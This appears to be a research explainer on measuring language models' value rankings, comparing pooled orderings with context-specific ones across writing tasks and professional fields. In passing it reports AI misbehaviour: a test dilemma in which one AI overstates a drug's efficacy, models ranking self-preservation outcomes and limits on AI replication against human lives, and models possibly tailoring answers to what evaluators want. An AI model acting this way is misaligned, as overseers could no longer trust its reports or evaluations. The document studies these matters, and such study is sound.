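# Context-conditional value rankings versus a single global ordering for AI models

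## How a model's values are ranked, and what pooling assumes

A value ranking is an ordering of values, such as honesty, privacy and care, that researchers infer from the choices a language model makes when two of those values conflict. Because one conflict reveals little, researchers collect a few thousand and use a statistical model to convert each value's wins and losses into a score, then list the values from most to least favoured. They use these lists to describe a model's character, compare models from different developers and look for early signs of risky behaviour.

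Most published lists are pooled rankings, also called global orderings. Each model gets one list, fitted to its choices from every setting at once, so choices made in a hospital, a classroom and a research laboratory all contribute to the same scores. This list is a fair summary only if the model orders its values the same way in each setting, and readers can't tell from the list whether it does.

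### From dilemmas to a table of scores

LitmusValues is a typical pooled ranking. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew up 16 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the developers' models should behave. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each of 1,040 short yes-or-no questions about AI risk into ten dilemmas with different settings, then randomly selected 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 that resulted. In one dilemma, an AI that monitors others discovers that a second AI has overstated how well an experimental drug works, and that sick children will die without the drug. The model under test must answer only "Action 1" or "Action 2".

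Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values behind each action, so if a model chose to report the truth about the drug, that counted as a win for truthfulness over collaboration and protection. Two human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the listed values supported the actions at 4.25 out of 5 on average. Chiu and colleagues converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and ranked the 16 values for each model. Privacy ranked first or second for every flagship model in their comparison, while creativity, adaptability and learning consistently ranked near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

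This procedure makes the scores somewhat rough. An action usually carries several values, and choosing it counts as a win for all of them, so a value that often appears with truthfulness is often credited with a win when truthfulness wins. In one of the published examples, both actions carry the value of protection.

A forced choice also turns indifference into wins and losses that look like any others. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put the same dilemmas to 24 models and also let them answer that the two options were equal or that it depends. The Mistral 3 8B variants then gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing a side. A model whose priorities vary with context would be expected to answer "it depends", but a habit of hedging could also produce that answer.

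### Fitting three values by hand

An Elo system adjusts its ratings a little after every contest. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe this as a step-by-step way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in the 1920s and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each value gets a positive strength. If privacy has strength a and care has strength b, then

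P(privacy beats care) = a / (a + b)

If two values have strengths a and b, the odds that the first beats the second are a to b. A value's score is the logarithm of its strength, so the log-odds that one value beats another equal the difference between their scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so one score can be set to zero, and a list of n values has n − 1 free parameters. The method works for very long lists. Tim's *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked 3,302 values for each of several language models, using a single pooled fit per model.

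Suppose a model faces 45 dilemmas among three values, 15 for each pair, with these invented results:

| Winner | over privacy | over care | over creativity | Total wins (of 30) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | – | 11 | 11 | 22 | 73% |
| Care | 4 | – | 11 | 15 | 50% |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | – | 8 | 27% |

At the best-fitting strengths, each value's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Butler and Whelan (2000) start from this property in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*. Zermelo's method finds those strengths by repetition, starting with every strength at 1. Each round divides each value's total wins by a sum with one term per opponent, which is the number of contests between the two divided by the sum of their current strengths. For privacy that sum is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15, so its new strength is 22/15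 = 1.47. Care gets 15/15 = 1 and creativity 8/15 = 0.53. Scaled so that creativity is 1, the strengths of privacy, care and creativity are now 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. A second round moves them to 3.50 : 2.04 : 1, a third to 3.76 : 2.03 : 1, and they settle at 4 : 2 : 1.

The answer matches the win totals in the table. Privacy should beat care in four sixths of their 15 contests, which is 10, and creativity in four fifths of their 15, which is 12, for a total of 22. Care should get 5 + 10 = 15 wins and creativity 3 + 5 = 8. In natural logarithms the scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, neighboring values are about 120 points apart.

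The individual cells do not match as well, because the model has only two free parameters to fit three pairs. Privacy beat creativity 11 times, but the fitted count is 12. It also beat care 11 times, but the fitted count is 10. Once the schedule of contests is fixed, the fit uses only each value's total wins, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) call a "sufficient statistic" for strength in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If the three elevens were replaced with 10, 12 and 10, and the losses adjusted to match, the scores would be the same.

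The Thurstonian model instead gives each value a utility that varies from choice to choice, normally distributed around a fixed mean, and the value with the higher utility in a given choice wins. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually produce very similar fits, so it makes little difference that some work, including the *Utility Engineering* study by Mazeika and colleagues, uses the Thurstonian one.

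When every pair of values is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order of win rates, where a value's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The order can therefore be found without iterative fitting. Suppose privacy has a higher fitted strength than care. Privacy then has a better chance than care of beating any third value, and a better than even chance of beating care itself. Since both values have the same number of comparisons against each opponent, privacy has more expected wins. The fit makes expected wins equal to observed wins, so privacy also has the higher win rate.

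When some pairs meet more often than others, the order by fitted rating can differ from the order by raw win rate. Butler and Whelan fitted the model to the 1998 season of an American college football conference whose 16 teams played mostly within their own divisions. Tulsa won two of its eight games but ranked above Texas-El Paso, which won three, because the model adjusts for opponents' strength and Tulsa's opponents were stronger. The LitmusValues sampling does not ensure that all pairs of values meet equally often, so its ratings can differ from raw win rates in the same way.

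### What a single list takes for granted

A context is anything around a choice that may change it, such as the task, the professional field, the conversation so far, or the character the model is playing. A domain is a context defined by subject area, such as healthcare or defence. A persona is the character a model presents, either its default assistant character or one that a prompt or further training has given it.

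Three statistical models make different claims about what contexts do. The pooled fit gives each value a single score s:

log-odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j)

Under this model a context may change how often privacy and care collide, but never the odds once they do.

The stratified fit gives each value a separate score in each labelled context c:

log-odds that i beats j in context c = s(i, c) − s(j, c)

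Now privacy may lead in healthcare and trail in defence, and choices from one domain have no influence on the scores in the other.

The mixture model, or latent-class model, supposes that each group of choices (all those from one conversation, for instance) comes from one of several classes that nobody has observed. Class h accounts for a share w(h) of the groups and has its own scores:

log-odds that i beats j in class h = s(i, h) − s(j, h)

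A mixture is much harder to estimate than either of the other fits because the scores, the shares and the likely class of each group must all be inferred from the data at once.

The three differ a good deal in size. The shares in a mixture add up to one, so with H classes only H − 1 of the shares are free.

| Model | Free parameters | With 10 values and 7 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | n − 1 | 9 |
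| Stratified, C contexts | C × (n − 1) | 63 |
| Mixture, H classes | H × (n − 1) + (H − 1) | 19 for two classes, 29 for three |

Ten values form 45 pairs. If 3,000 choices are spread evenly over the pairs, a pooled fit has about 67 choices per pair. Splitting those choices evenly among seven contexts leaves fewer than ten per pair in each. Sparse data can also leave a value without a finite best-fitting score. Fang and colleagues point out that this happens when a value wins every comparison in a context. The analyst then has to penalize extreme scores to get an answer.

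Pooling choices across contexts can fail even when there is plenty of data. Suppose a model always ranks privacy first, care second and creativity third when it writes news. When it gives medical advice, its order is care, creativity, privacy, and when it writes fiction, its order is creativity, privacy, care. If equal numbers of choices from each context are pooled, privacy beats care, care beats creativity, and creativity beats privacy, each two times in three. Every value wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, and the pooled list describes none of the three contexts. Fang and colleagues use rock–paper–scissors to illustrate that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. In this example, the cycle comes entirely from mixing contexts, since the model's order within each one is consistent.

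That model is hypothetical, and real ones may be far more consistent across contexts. Chiu and colleagues compared value rankings across the five most common contexts in their dilemmas using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.762 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.692 for GPT-4o. They interpret this as consistency because both figures exceed the agreement between five differently worded sets of direct questions about the models' values (0.550 and 0.629). That is a fairly weak standard for consistency, since an alpha around 0.7 leaves room for real differences between contexts or for noise in five smaller samples, and we can't tell which from alpha alone.

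Scoring each value separately by whether it concerned humans or other AI systems produced a larger split. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher for humans than for AI systems and privacy 5.9 places higher, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. These are large differences on a list of 16, and the pooled table shows none of them. A single dilemma can involve both truthfulness towards humans and safety with respect to an AI, so this division doesn't separate the dilemmas into two groups, but it still breaks the assumption that each value has one score. The two rankings were more similar in more capable models, so pooling may suit those models better, at least with respect to the distinction between humans and AI systems.

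### Comparing two versions of a model

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. With no ties, n values, and d for the difference between a value's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a new version of a model moves care from third place to first among five values, and the two values above it each drop one place. The squared rank differences sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The same move at the top of a 16-value list gives 1 − 36/4,080, or 0.99, so two rankings of a long list can correlate highly even when their top values differ.

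Chiu and colleagues used this measure to compare models' choices in dilemmas with the values the same models picked when asked directly. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their direct answers and first in their choices, so if two tests use different question formats, the effect of the format could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

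Ranks also discard the distances between scores. In the LitmusValues table for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, privacy leads second-placed respect by 65 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 59% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, justice leads privacy by 11 points, or about 52%. A slight change in behaviour could swap Gemini's top two values, while a much larger change might leave Claude's ranking the same.

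A developer that replaces one version of a model with another wants to know whether the value ranking has changed between them, a change called drift. If the drift is the same in every context, the pooled fit is the best available way to measure it, because it uses every choice to estimate only nine numbers. If the drift occurs only in some contexts, the unchanged contexts dilute it, so a high correlation between the two pooled lists might mean that the ranking did not change or that it changed a lot in one context.

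A stratified fit could tell those cases apart if someone labelled the right contexts in advance and collected enough choices in each. However, making seven separate comparisons increases the risk that at least one will show an apparent change by chance. A mixture model needs no labels, but the classes it finds may not match anything a developer would recognise. Which risk is more acceptable depends on how much models reorder their values between contexts, and whether training can change the order in one context without changing it in the others.

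## One utility scale, refitted under five writing tasks

The strongest evidence for a single ordering comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Each outcome is a short description of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

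They then fitted one Thurstonian model to each language model's choices. Every outcome gets a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that outcome x beats outcome y is

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the first should win 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so an algorithm kept selecting pairs whose estimated means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.

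### The case for one scale

Mazeika and colleagues left some choices out of the fitting and used the scale to predict them. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

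They also checked whether the scale moved when the prompt changed. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, altered the punctuation, reworded the question and relabelled the options. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another. The correlations were also strong when the question came after a long software-engineering problem.

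That last test is the closest to a change of context, but the software problem was unrelated to the choice that followed, so there was little reason for it to affect the choice. In a writing task, by contrast, the choice becomes part of what the model is writing. Prompts that assign a persona can change the scale. When the researchers told a model to answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities correlated at only 0.13.

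Later work supports the claim that choices become more orderly as models improve. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate. The evidence from professional tasks was weaker. After the researchers excluded the models most prone to choosing an option by its position, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance.

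In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian scales for seven models in each of four outcome domains: people saved by religion, people saved by nationality, animals saved by species, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the worst scored 0.889. These accuracies are high, but each fit covers only one kind of outcome, so they don't test whether a single scale can hold both policies and human lives. Some choices may also have been easy to predict, because outcomes in three of the domains combined a group with a number saved. Policies had no such numbers, and their average accuracy was the lowest, at 0.921.

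High accuracy and few cycles in answers to bare questions don't rule out a different order when the model writes a news article.

### Where a single scale predicts poorly

Tim's fits to 3,302 values were much more uneven. Tim repeatedly fitted the Bradley–Terry model to a random 90% of the data and used it to predict the other 10%. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o is one of the two models whose utilities Mazeika and colleagues found stable under rewording.

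The two tests differ in several ways that could explain this. Tim's data came from realistic user requests that set one value against another. The models answered in free text, and a grader scored each answer for both values. There were 43,960 requests, or about 27 comparisons per value, which is few for such a long list. The small number of comparisons can't explain the whole gap between models, though, because Grok-4 and o4-mini answered the same requests.

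Tim also tested whether the rankings of four models held up in longer conversations. An automated auditor probed 20 pairs of values, four times each, and a grader scored how strongly the model expressed each value. The rankings predicted which value the model would express more strongly better than chance, and were more accurate when the two values' scores in the ranking were far apart. Grok-4's scores for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.10, which implies odds of about 1,200 to one that it prefers the higher-scoring value. GPT-4.1-mini's scores differ by 1.73, which implies odds of less than six to one. A change of format that could reverse GPT-4.1-mini's preference might have no visible effect on Grok-4's.

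Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested fine distinctions directly. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying the feature that made the outcome desirable or undesirable. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's values are coherent, a more desirable version should win at least as often as a less desirable one against the same statement.

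On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences were free of reversals. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked it 97.3% of the time when the two were compared directly. A version's place in the sequence also helped predict held-out choices. The share of sequences without reversals did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning switched off, it was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full model. Reasoning raised all three rates, but Mini's was still the highest.

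This is a strict test, because one small dip in any of the seven steps counts as a failure. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training beyond predicting text, passed only 10.1% of the time. But a curve without reversals accounted for about 96% of the variation in its win rates, so the test mostly detects small errors in a broadly correct order. Ajayi and colleagues used the same type of prompt throughout, so neighbouring outcomes can swap places even when the context stays the same. A comparison between contexts has to separate real shifts from this kind of inconsistency.

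### The same outcomes in five contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by fitting a separate Thurstonian scale for each of five contexts. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The fifth, which they call neutral, was the bare question from earlier studies.

Each writing-task prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post," followed by the two options and an instruction to reason within that task and choose one. The model could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before choosing. The researchers used writing tasks partly because the prompts did not assign the model a persona, and partly because people usually give models a task rather than an isolated question.

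They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cut Mazeika's list to 50 outcomes in six domains so that they could compare all 1,225 pairs. In each of five contexts, they presented every pair ten times in each order. This produced 122,500 votes per model, or 24,500 for each context's scale, so thin data is much less of a problem here than in Tim's fits.

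The five scales need a common zero point to be comparable. Trhlik and colleagues included the outcome "No change from the current state occurs" and set its utility to zero in every context, so a positive utility means the model tends to choose that outcome over the status quo. If they had set each context's average to zero instead, a large shift in a few outcomes would appear to move all the others. The choice of zero point doesn't change the order of outcomes, but it greatly affects exchange rates.

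### Stable broad order, unstable local order

The five scales agreed closely overall, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts across the 50 outcomes. In every context, models generally ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt.

Individual outcomes moved more than this suggests. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each outcome in each model changed rank between each pair of contexts, and found a significant change in 21.9% of cases after correcting for the large number of tests. 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. This figure is higher partly because five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome has ten chances to show a change. The average move, including those that weren't significant, was 2.5 places out of 50.

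A high correlation can coexist with this much movement because most of it comes from the large gaps between kinds of outcome. Suppose the 14 outcomes about human life sit next to each other in the ranking, and a change of context reverses their order completely. The squared rank differences then sum to 14 × (14² − 1) / 3 = 910. For a list of 50,

ρ = 1 − 6 × 910 / (50 × 2,499) = 0.956

The correlation within the human-life outcomes is −1, yet the overall correlation is almost exactly the average the researchers observed. Mazeika and colleagues also measured robustness by correlating whole lists, so their checks could have missed local changes like this.

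Outcomes with similar utilities are the easiest to reorder. The human-life outcomes are one death averted and one healthy year of life added in each of seven world regions. A model may value averting a death in Europe almost the same as averting one in South Asia, so a small shift in utility is enough to reverse their order. No plausible shift would rank nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

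Correlations within each domain show where the order was least stable. The averages below cover all five models.

| Domain | Outcomes | Average over all pairs of contexts | Average for each model's worst pair | Lowest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 14 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.42 (Qwen) |
| Animals | 9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 (Claude) |
| Self-preservation | 4 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 (Mistral) |
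| Money | 11 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 (Claude) |
| AI agency | 6 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 (Llama 8B) |
| World events | 6 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 (Qwen and Mistral) |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most where a ranking has the least objective basis. The results for human life and animals fit that conclusion, but the spacing of items on the utility scale could explain part of the pattern. The researchers note that their world events lie far apart, with disasters at one end and very little in the middle. A list of similar disasters might have been just as unstable as the list of similar lives.

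The self-preservation figures also need careful reading because that domain has only four outcomes. Mistral's 0.40 could result from a single outcome moving past two others, and Claude's low of 0.80 results from two adjacent outcomes swapping places. The other three models kept the same order in every context.

However, a domain can keep its internal order and still move relative to everything else, which correlations within domains don't detect. In Llama 70B, the four self-preservation outcomes stayed in the same order, but they moved by an average of 2.5 places in the full list, and 35% of the tests on them were significant.

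One of the outcomes is that an AI system "is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification". For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts. An evaluator who wanted to know whether Claude puts limits on AI above a human life would get a different answer depending on the writing task.

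Of the five models, Claude had the largest number of significant changes (33% of its changes) and Llama 8B the smallest (12%). Their outcomes moved by similar amounts, 2.6 places on average for Claude and 2.7 for Llama 8B, so the size of the changes doesn't support the idea that more capable models respond more to context. Llama 8B probably answered less consistently within each context, which would make a real shift harder to detect.

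### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used the distances between utilities to work out how many units of one good a model would trade for another. For each good they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then found the quantities at which two curves reach the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The figure attracted attention because the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

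Exchange rates of this kind are sensitive to small errors. If two goods have curves with the same slope a, raising one curve by 0.69 × a doubles or halves the rate between them. A shift in utility that changes few ranks can therefore change the exchange rate greatly.

Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, ignoring the sign. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest ratio in any of the five contexts by the smallest. The median result averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, about 1.55-fold.

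These ratios depend on the "no change" anchor. Suppose a life saved has a utility of 3 and a sum of money has a utility of 1, so the ratio is 3. If a Reddit prompt makes the status quo less attractive by one unit and changes nothing else, the utilities become 4 and 2, and the ratio falls to 2. The exchange rate shifts by a factor of 1.5, although the gap between lives and money is still 2 units. This may well have happened with at least one model, Mistral, which rated the status quo much lower in the Reddit context.

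Ratios also become extreme when the outcome in the denominator has a utility close to zero, which probably explains why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155 in Mistral. The median is less affected by these extremes, so it is the better guide.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that the rate between money and a human life varied 1.89-fold at the median, which they interpret as the price of a life nearly doubling. But their figure is a ratio of utilities. If the utility of money is logarithmic, doubling that ratio could change the dollar price by far more than a factor of two.

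### Comparison with rewording and temperature

To judge whether these shifts are large, we need to know how much a ranking moves when only the wording changes. Trhlik and colleagues measured this in a second experiment, in which the same five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Two of the traits, democracy and life expectancy, have established measures, while the other four are matters of opinion, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. Each country's score was the number of comparisons it won minus the number it lost.

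For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts produced different choices across the 105 pairs of countries. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 tests. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 70B with reworded prompts, and again at different temperature settings, which control how random the model's output is.

| What changed (Llama 70B only) | Significant tests | Share |
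|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

These tests used a 5% threshold, so about 5% of them would be significant by chance. The share of significant results for temperature was no higher than that. Rewording had a small effect at most. It moved a country by 0.36 places on average, while a change of context moved it by 1.03 places on the four traits that are matters of opinion. The differences between contexts also reappeared under the new wording, so they don't depend on one way of phrasing "write a news article".

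This is good evidence that context matters more than phrasing, but it covers one model and one kind of question. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison for the 50 outcomes, or for Claude, whose exchange rates shifted most.

Trhlik and colleagues let models reason before answering, while Mazeika and colleagues allowed only a single letter, which could account for some of the disagreement between the two studies. When Trhlik and colleagues removed the reasoning step for Qwen, the average correlation between contexts rose from 0.95 to 0.98, the share of outcomes with a significant change fell from 70% to 56%, and the median shift in exchange rates fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. But on the country questions, removing it for Llama 70B raised the number of significant tests from 22 to 41 of 60, apparently because the answers became more consistent within each context. Reasoning may enlarge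 some effects of context, but context also has effects without it.

### The neutral prompt as a context

The neutral ranking does not lie in the middle of the others, though it should if the bare question measured a model's values without any context, as earlier studies assumed. Reddit was the most distinctive of the five contexts, and pairs that included it showed 39% larger shifts in rank than pairs that did not. Neutral was the second most distinctive, and the largest average shift, 3.5 places, was between neutral and Reddit. News, school and vlog differed from one another by only about two places.

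The country rankings show this more clearly. Kerche and colleagues had earlier concluded from bare questions that ChatGPT consistently favours the Global North, meaning richer countries such as Switzerland and Canada. Trhlik and colleagues measured the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries in each context. On matters of opinion, the neutral prompt moved all five models towards the North relative to their own averages, and the vlog script moved them towards the South. In Llama 70B, the gap was 2.68 places under the neutral prompt and 0.67 in the vlog. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would find a real bias but overstate its strength in other kinds of writing.

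The models' reasoning differed too. Under the neutral prompt they wrote formal prose, much like a school essay, and hedged more than in any other context. They tended to reach a verdict in the last third of the text, compared with about halfway through in news articles.

Pooled rankings still normally come from bare questions. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries for several 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It combines answers to two to four differently worded questions, such as whom the model would rather work for and whom it trusts more. It also publishes separate ranks for each question, which helps show how the question affects the ranking. But every prompt uses the same system message, "You are a helpful assistant", and none sets a writing task. Given the results above, the dashboard's rankings describe one context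 and may not be typical of others.

### Preferences, guesses about the user, and written answers

A shift between contexts doesn't necessarily mean the model's values have changed. When it writes a vlog script for someone else to speak, the model may choose Brazil over Switzerland because it expects a vlogger to do so, or because it thinks the user would like a livelier script. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a change in preference from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects.

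Predicting what a model will write in a given context requires the ranking for that context, whatever caused the shift. It is harder to tell whether the model has goals of its own, because a single stable preference could produce all five rankings if the model also adjusts its answers to the likely audience for each task. The neutral prompt doesn't solve this, since a model can also tailor its answers to what a researcher who asks bare questions would like to hear.

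Zhou and Ackerman give another reason to be cautious about treating these scales as goals. They told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low on the model's own fitted scale. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the work written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work written after an explicit appeal to try hard over work from ordinary prompts 76.8% of the time, so they could detect better work when there was any. A preference could still guide what a model says without affecting how hard it tries, but the result makes it less likely that the scales measure something like desire.

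The study of the five contexts used only English prompts and left out legal, medical and research writing, where professional norms might make a model's choices more consistent or shift them. Rankings by professional field cover some of these omitted areas.

The five-task study also ended every prompt with a choice between two options, even when the model was supposedly writing an article. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate et al., 2026) let models answer in their own words instead. Its system, ConflictScope, takes a list of values, generates situations in which two of them conflict, and writes a message from a user in each situation. It then infers a ranking of the values from the model's answers. Models supported protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones.

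This change has a consistent direction, so collecting more multiple-choice answers would not remove it. A developer who relied on a multiple-choice ranking would probably overestimate how much weight the model gives to preventing harm when it talks to users. Instructions can also change the ranking. When Liu and colleagues put a detailed order of values in the system prompt, the models' agreement with that order improved by 14%.

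## Seven professional fields ranked separately

The PRISM benchmark produces a separate value ranking for each of seven professional fields, as well as a pooled one. The fields are healthcare, law, defence, education, business, technology and personal care, which includes counselling. The AI Integrity Organization, a Swiss nonprofit that Seulki Lee founded and runs, used PRISM to test eight models in March and April 2026. Several were small, inexpensive versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

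### Ten values in 45 pairs

PRISM uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which fall into four families. Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) and benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) involve concern for others. Power (status and control over people and resources) and achievement (personal success) involve self-interest. Security, conformity and tradition involve preserving the existing order, while self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge) involve openness to change. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-interest.

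Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. According to Schwartz (2022), people almost everywhere experience conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) presents evidence for the theory from 82 countries. Individuals' priorities differed a lot, but most societies had a similar average order. This means that nobody chose the list to suit a particular AI developer, but it doesn't show that a language model's values form the same circle.

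The benchmark covers all 45 pairs of values in each of the seven fields, at three levels of severity and with three deadlines. For each of these 2,835 conditions, the model writes five different stories in which the two values conflict and chooses a side in each, for a total of 14,175 dilemmas per model. The organisation set the temperature to 0, so the models almost always gave their most likely answer.

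Within each field, every pair of values is compared 45 times, and each value takes part in 405 comparisons. Because all pairs are compared equally often, ranking the values by win rate gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry model.

### The pooled order and the order in defence

Over all seven fields, four of the eight models put universalism first and four put security first. In defence, security came first for six.

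| Model | First overall | First in defence | Power's rank overall | Power's rank in defence | Power's win rate in defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Universalism | Universalism | 10 | 10 | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Universalism | Universalism | 10 | 7 | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Universalism | Security | 9 | 6 | 43.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Universalism | Security | 8 | 6 | 42.7% |
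| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Security | Security | 9 | 8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Security | Security | 7 | 6 | 46.7% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Security | Security | 7 | 4 | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Security | Security | 5 | 5 | 65.9% |

The top value changed for two models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the defence results for both show a clear preference for security over universalism. For DeepSeek, security lost only 3.7% of its 405 comparisons in defence, or about 15. Even if all those losses were to universalism, security still won 30 of the 45 direct conflicts between the two values. The same calculation for Qwen gives at least 36 of 45.

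Power rose three places for Gemma, DeepSeek and Mimo, but some ranks in the table depend on tiny gaps. Power ranked sixth for DeepSeek at 43.0%, between tradition at 43.5% and achievement at 41.5%, and chance could reorder values that close together. For Claude Haiku, power stayed last even though power's win rate rose from 5.3% overall to 11.9% in defence.

The other fields pulled the models in different directions:

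| Field | Universalism first | Security first | Another value first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 6 models | 2 | 0 |
| Personal care | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Law | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Business | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Technology | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Education | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defence | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The two exceptions in education were Grok, which ranked self-direction first, and Gemini, which ranked benevolence first. A list pooled across fields would put security first for both.

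All eight models also favoured security more when the decision was immediate than when it was long-term, by 2.6 to 21.4 percentage points. A ranking for a single field therefore still averages over situations in which the model may choose differently.

### Claude Haiku in healthcare

Claude Haiku ranked universalism first and power last in the pooled list and in both healthcare and defence. Most changes were in the middle of the order.

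| Value | All fields | Healthcare | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 92.2% (1) | 94.3% (1) | 96.5% (1) |
| Security | 77.7% (2) | 68.4% (3) | 84.4% (2) |
| Benevolence | 70.9% (3) | 60.5% (4) | 75.2% (3) |
| Self-direction | 64.3% (4) | 72.8% (2) | 43.7% (6) |
| Tradition | 45.4% (5) | 50.8% (5) | 49.3% (5) |
| Conformity | 43.8% (6) | 33.8% (8) | 60.0% (4) |
| Achievement | 37.7% (7) | 26.9% (9) | 37.7% (7) |
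| Stimulation | 32.3% (8) | 39.2% (7) | 22.1% (8) |
| Hedonism | 28.2% (9) | 49.4% (6) | 17.7% (9) |
| Power | 5.3% (10) | 2.5% (10) | 11.9% (10) |

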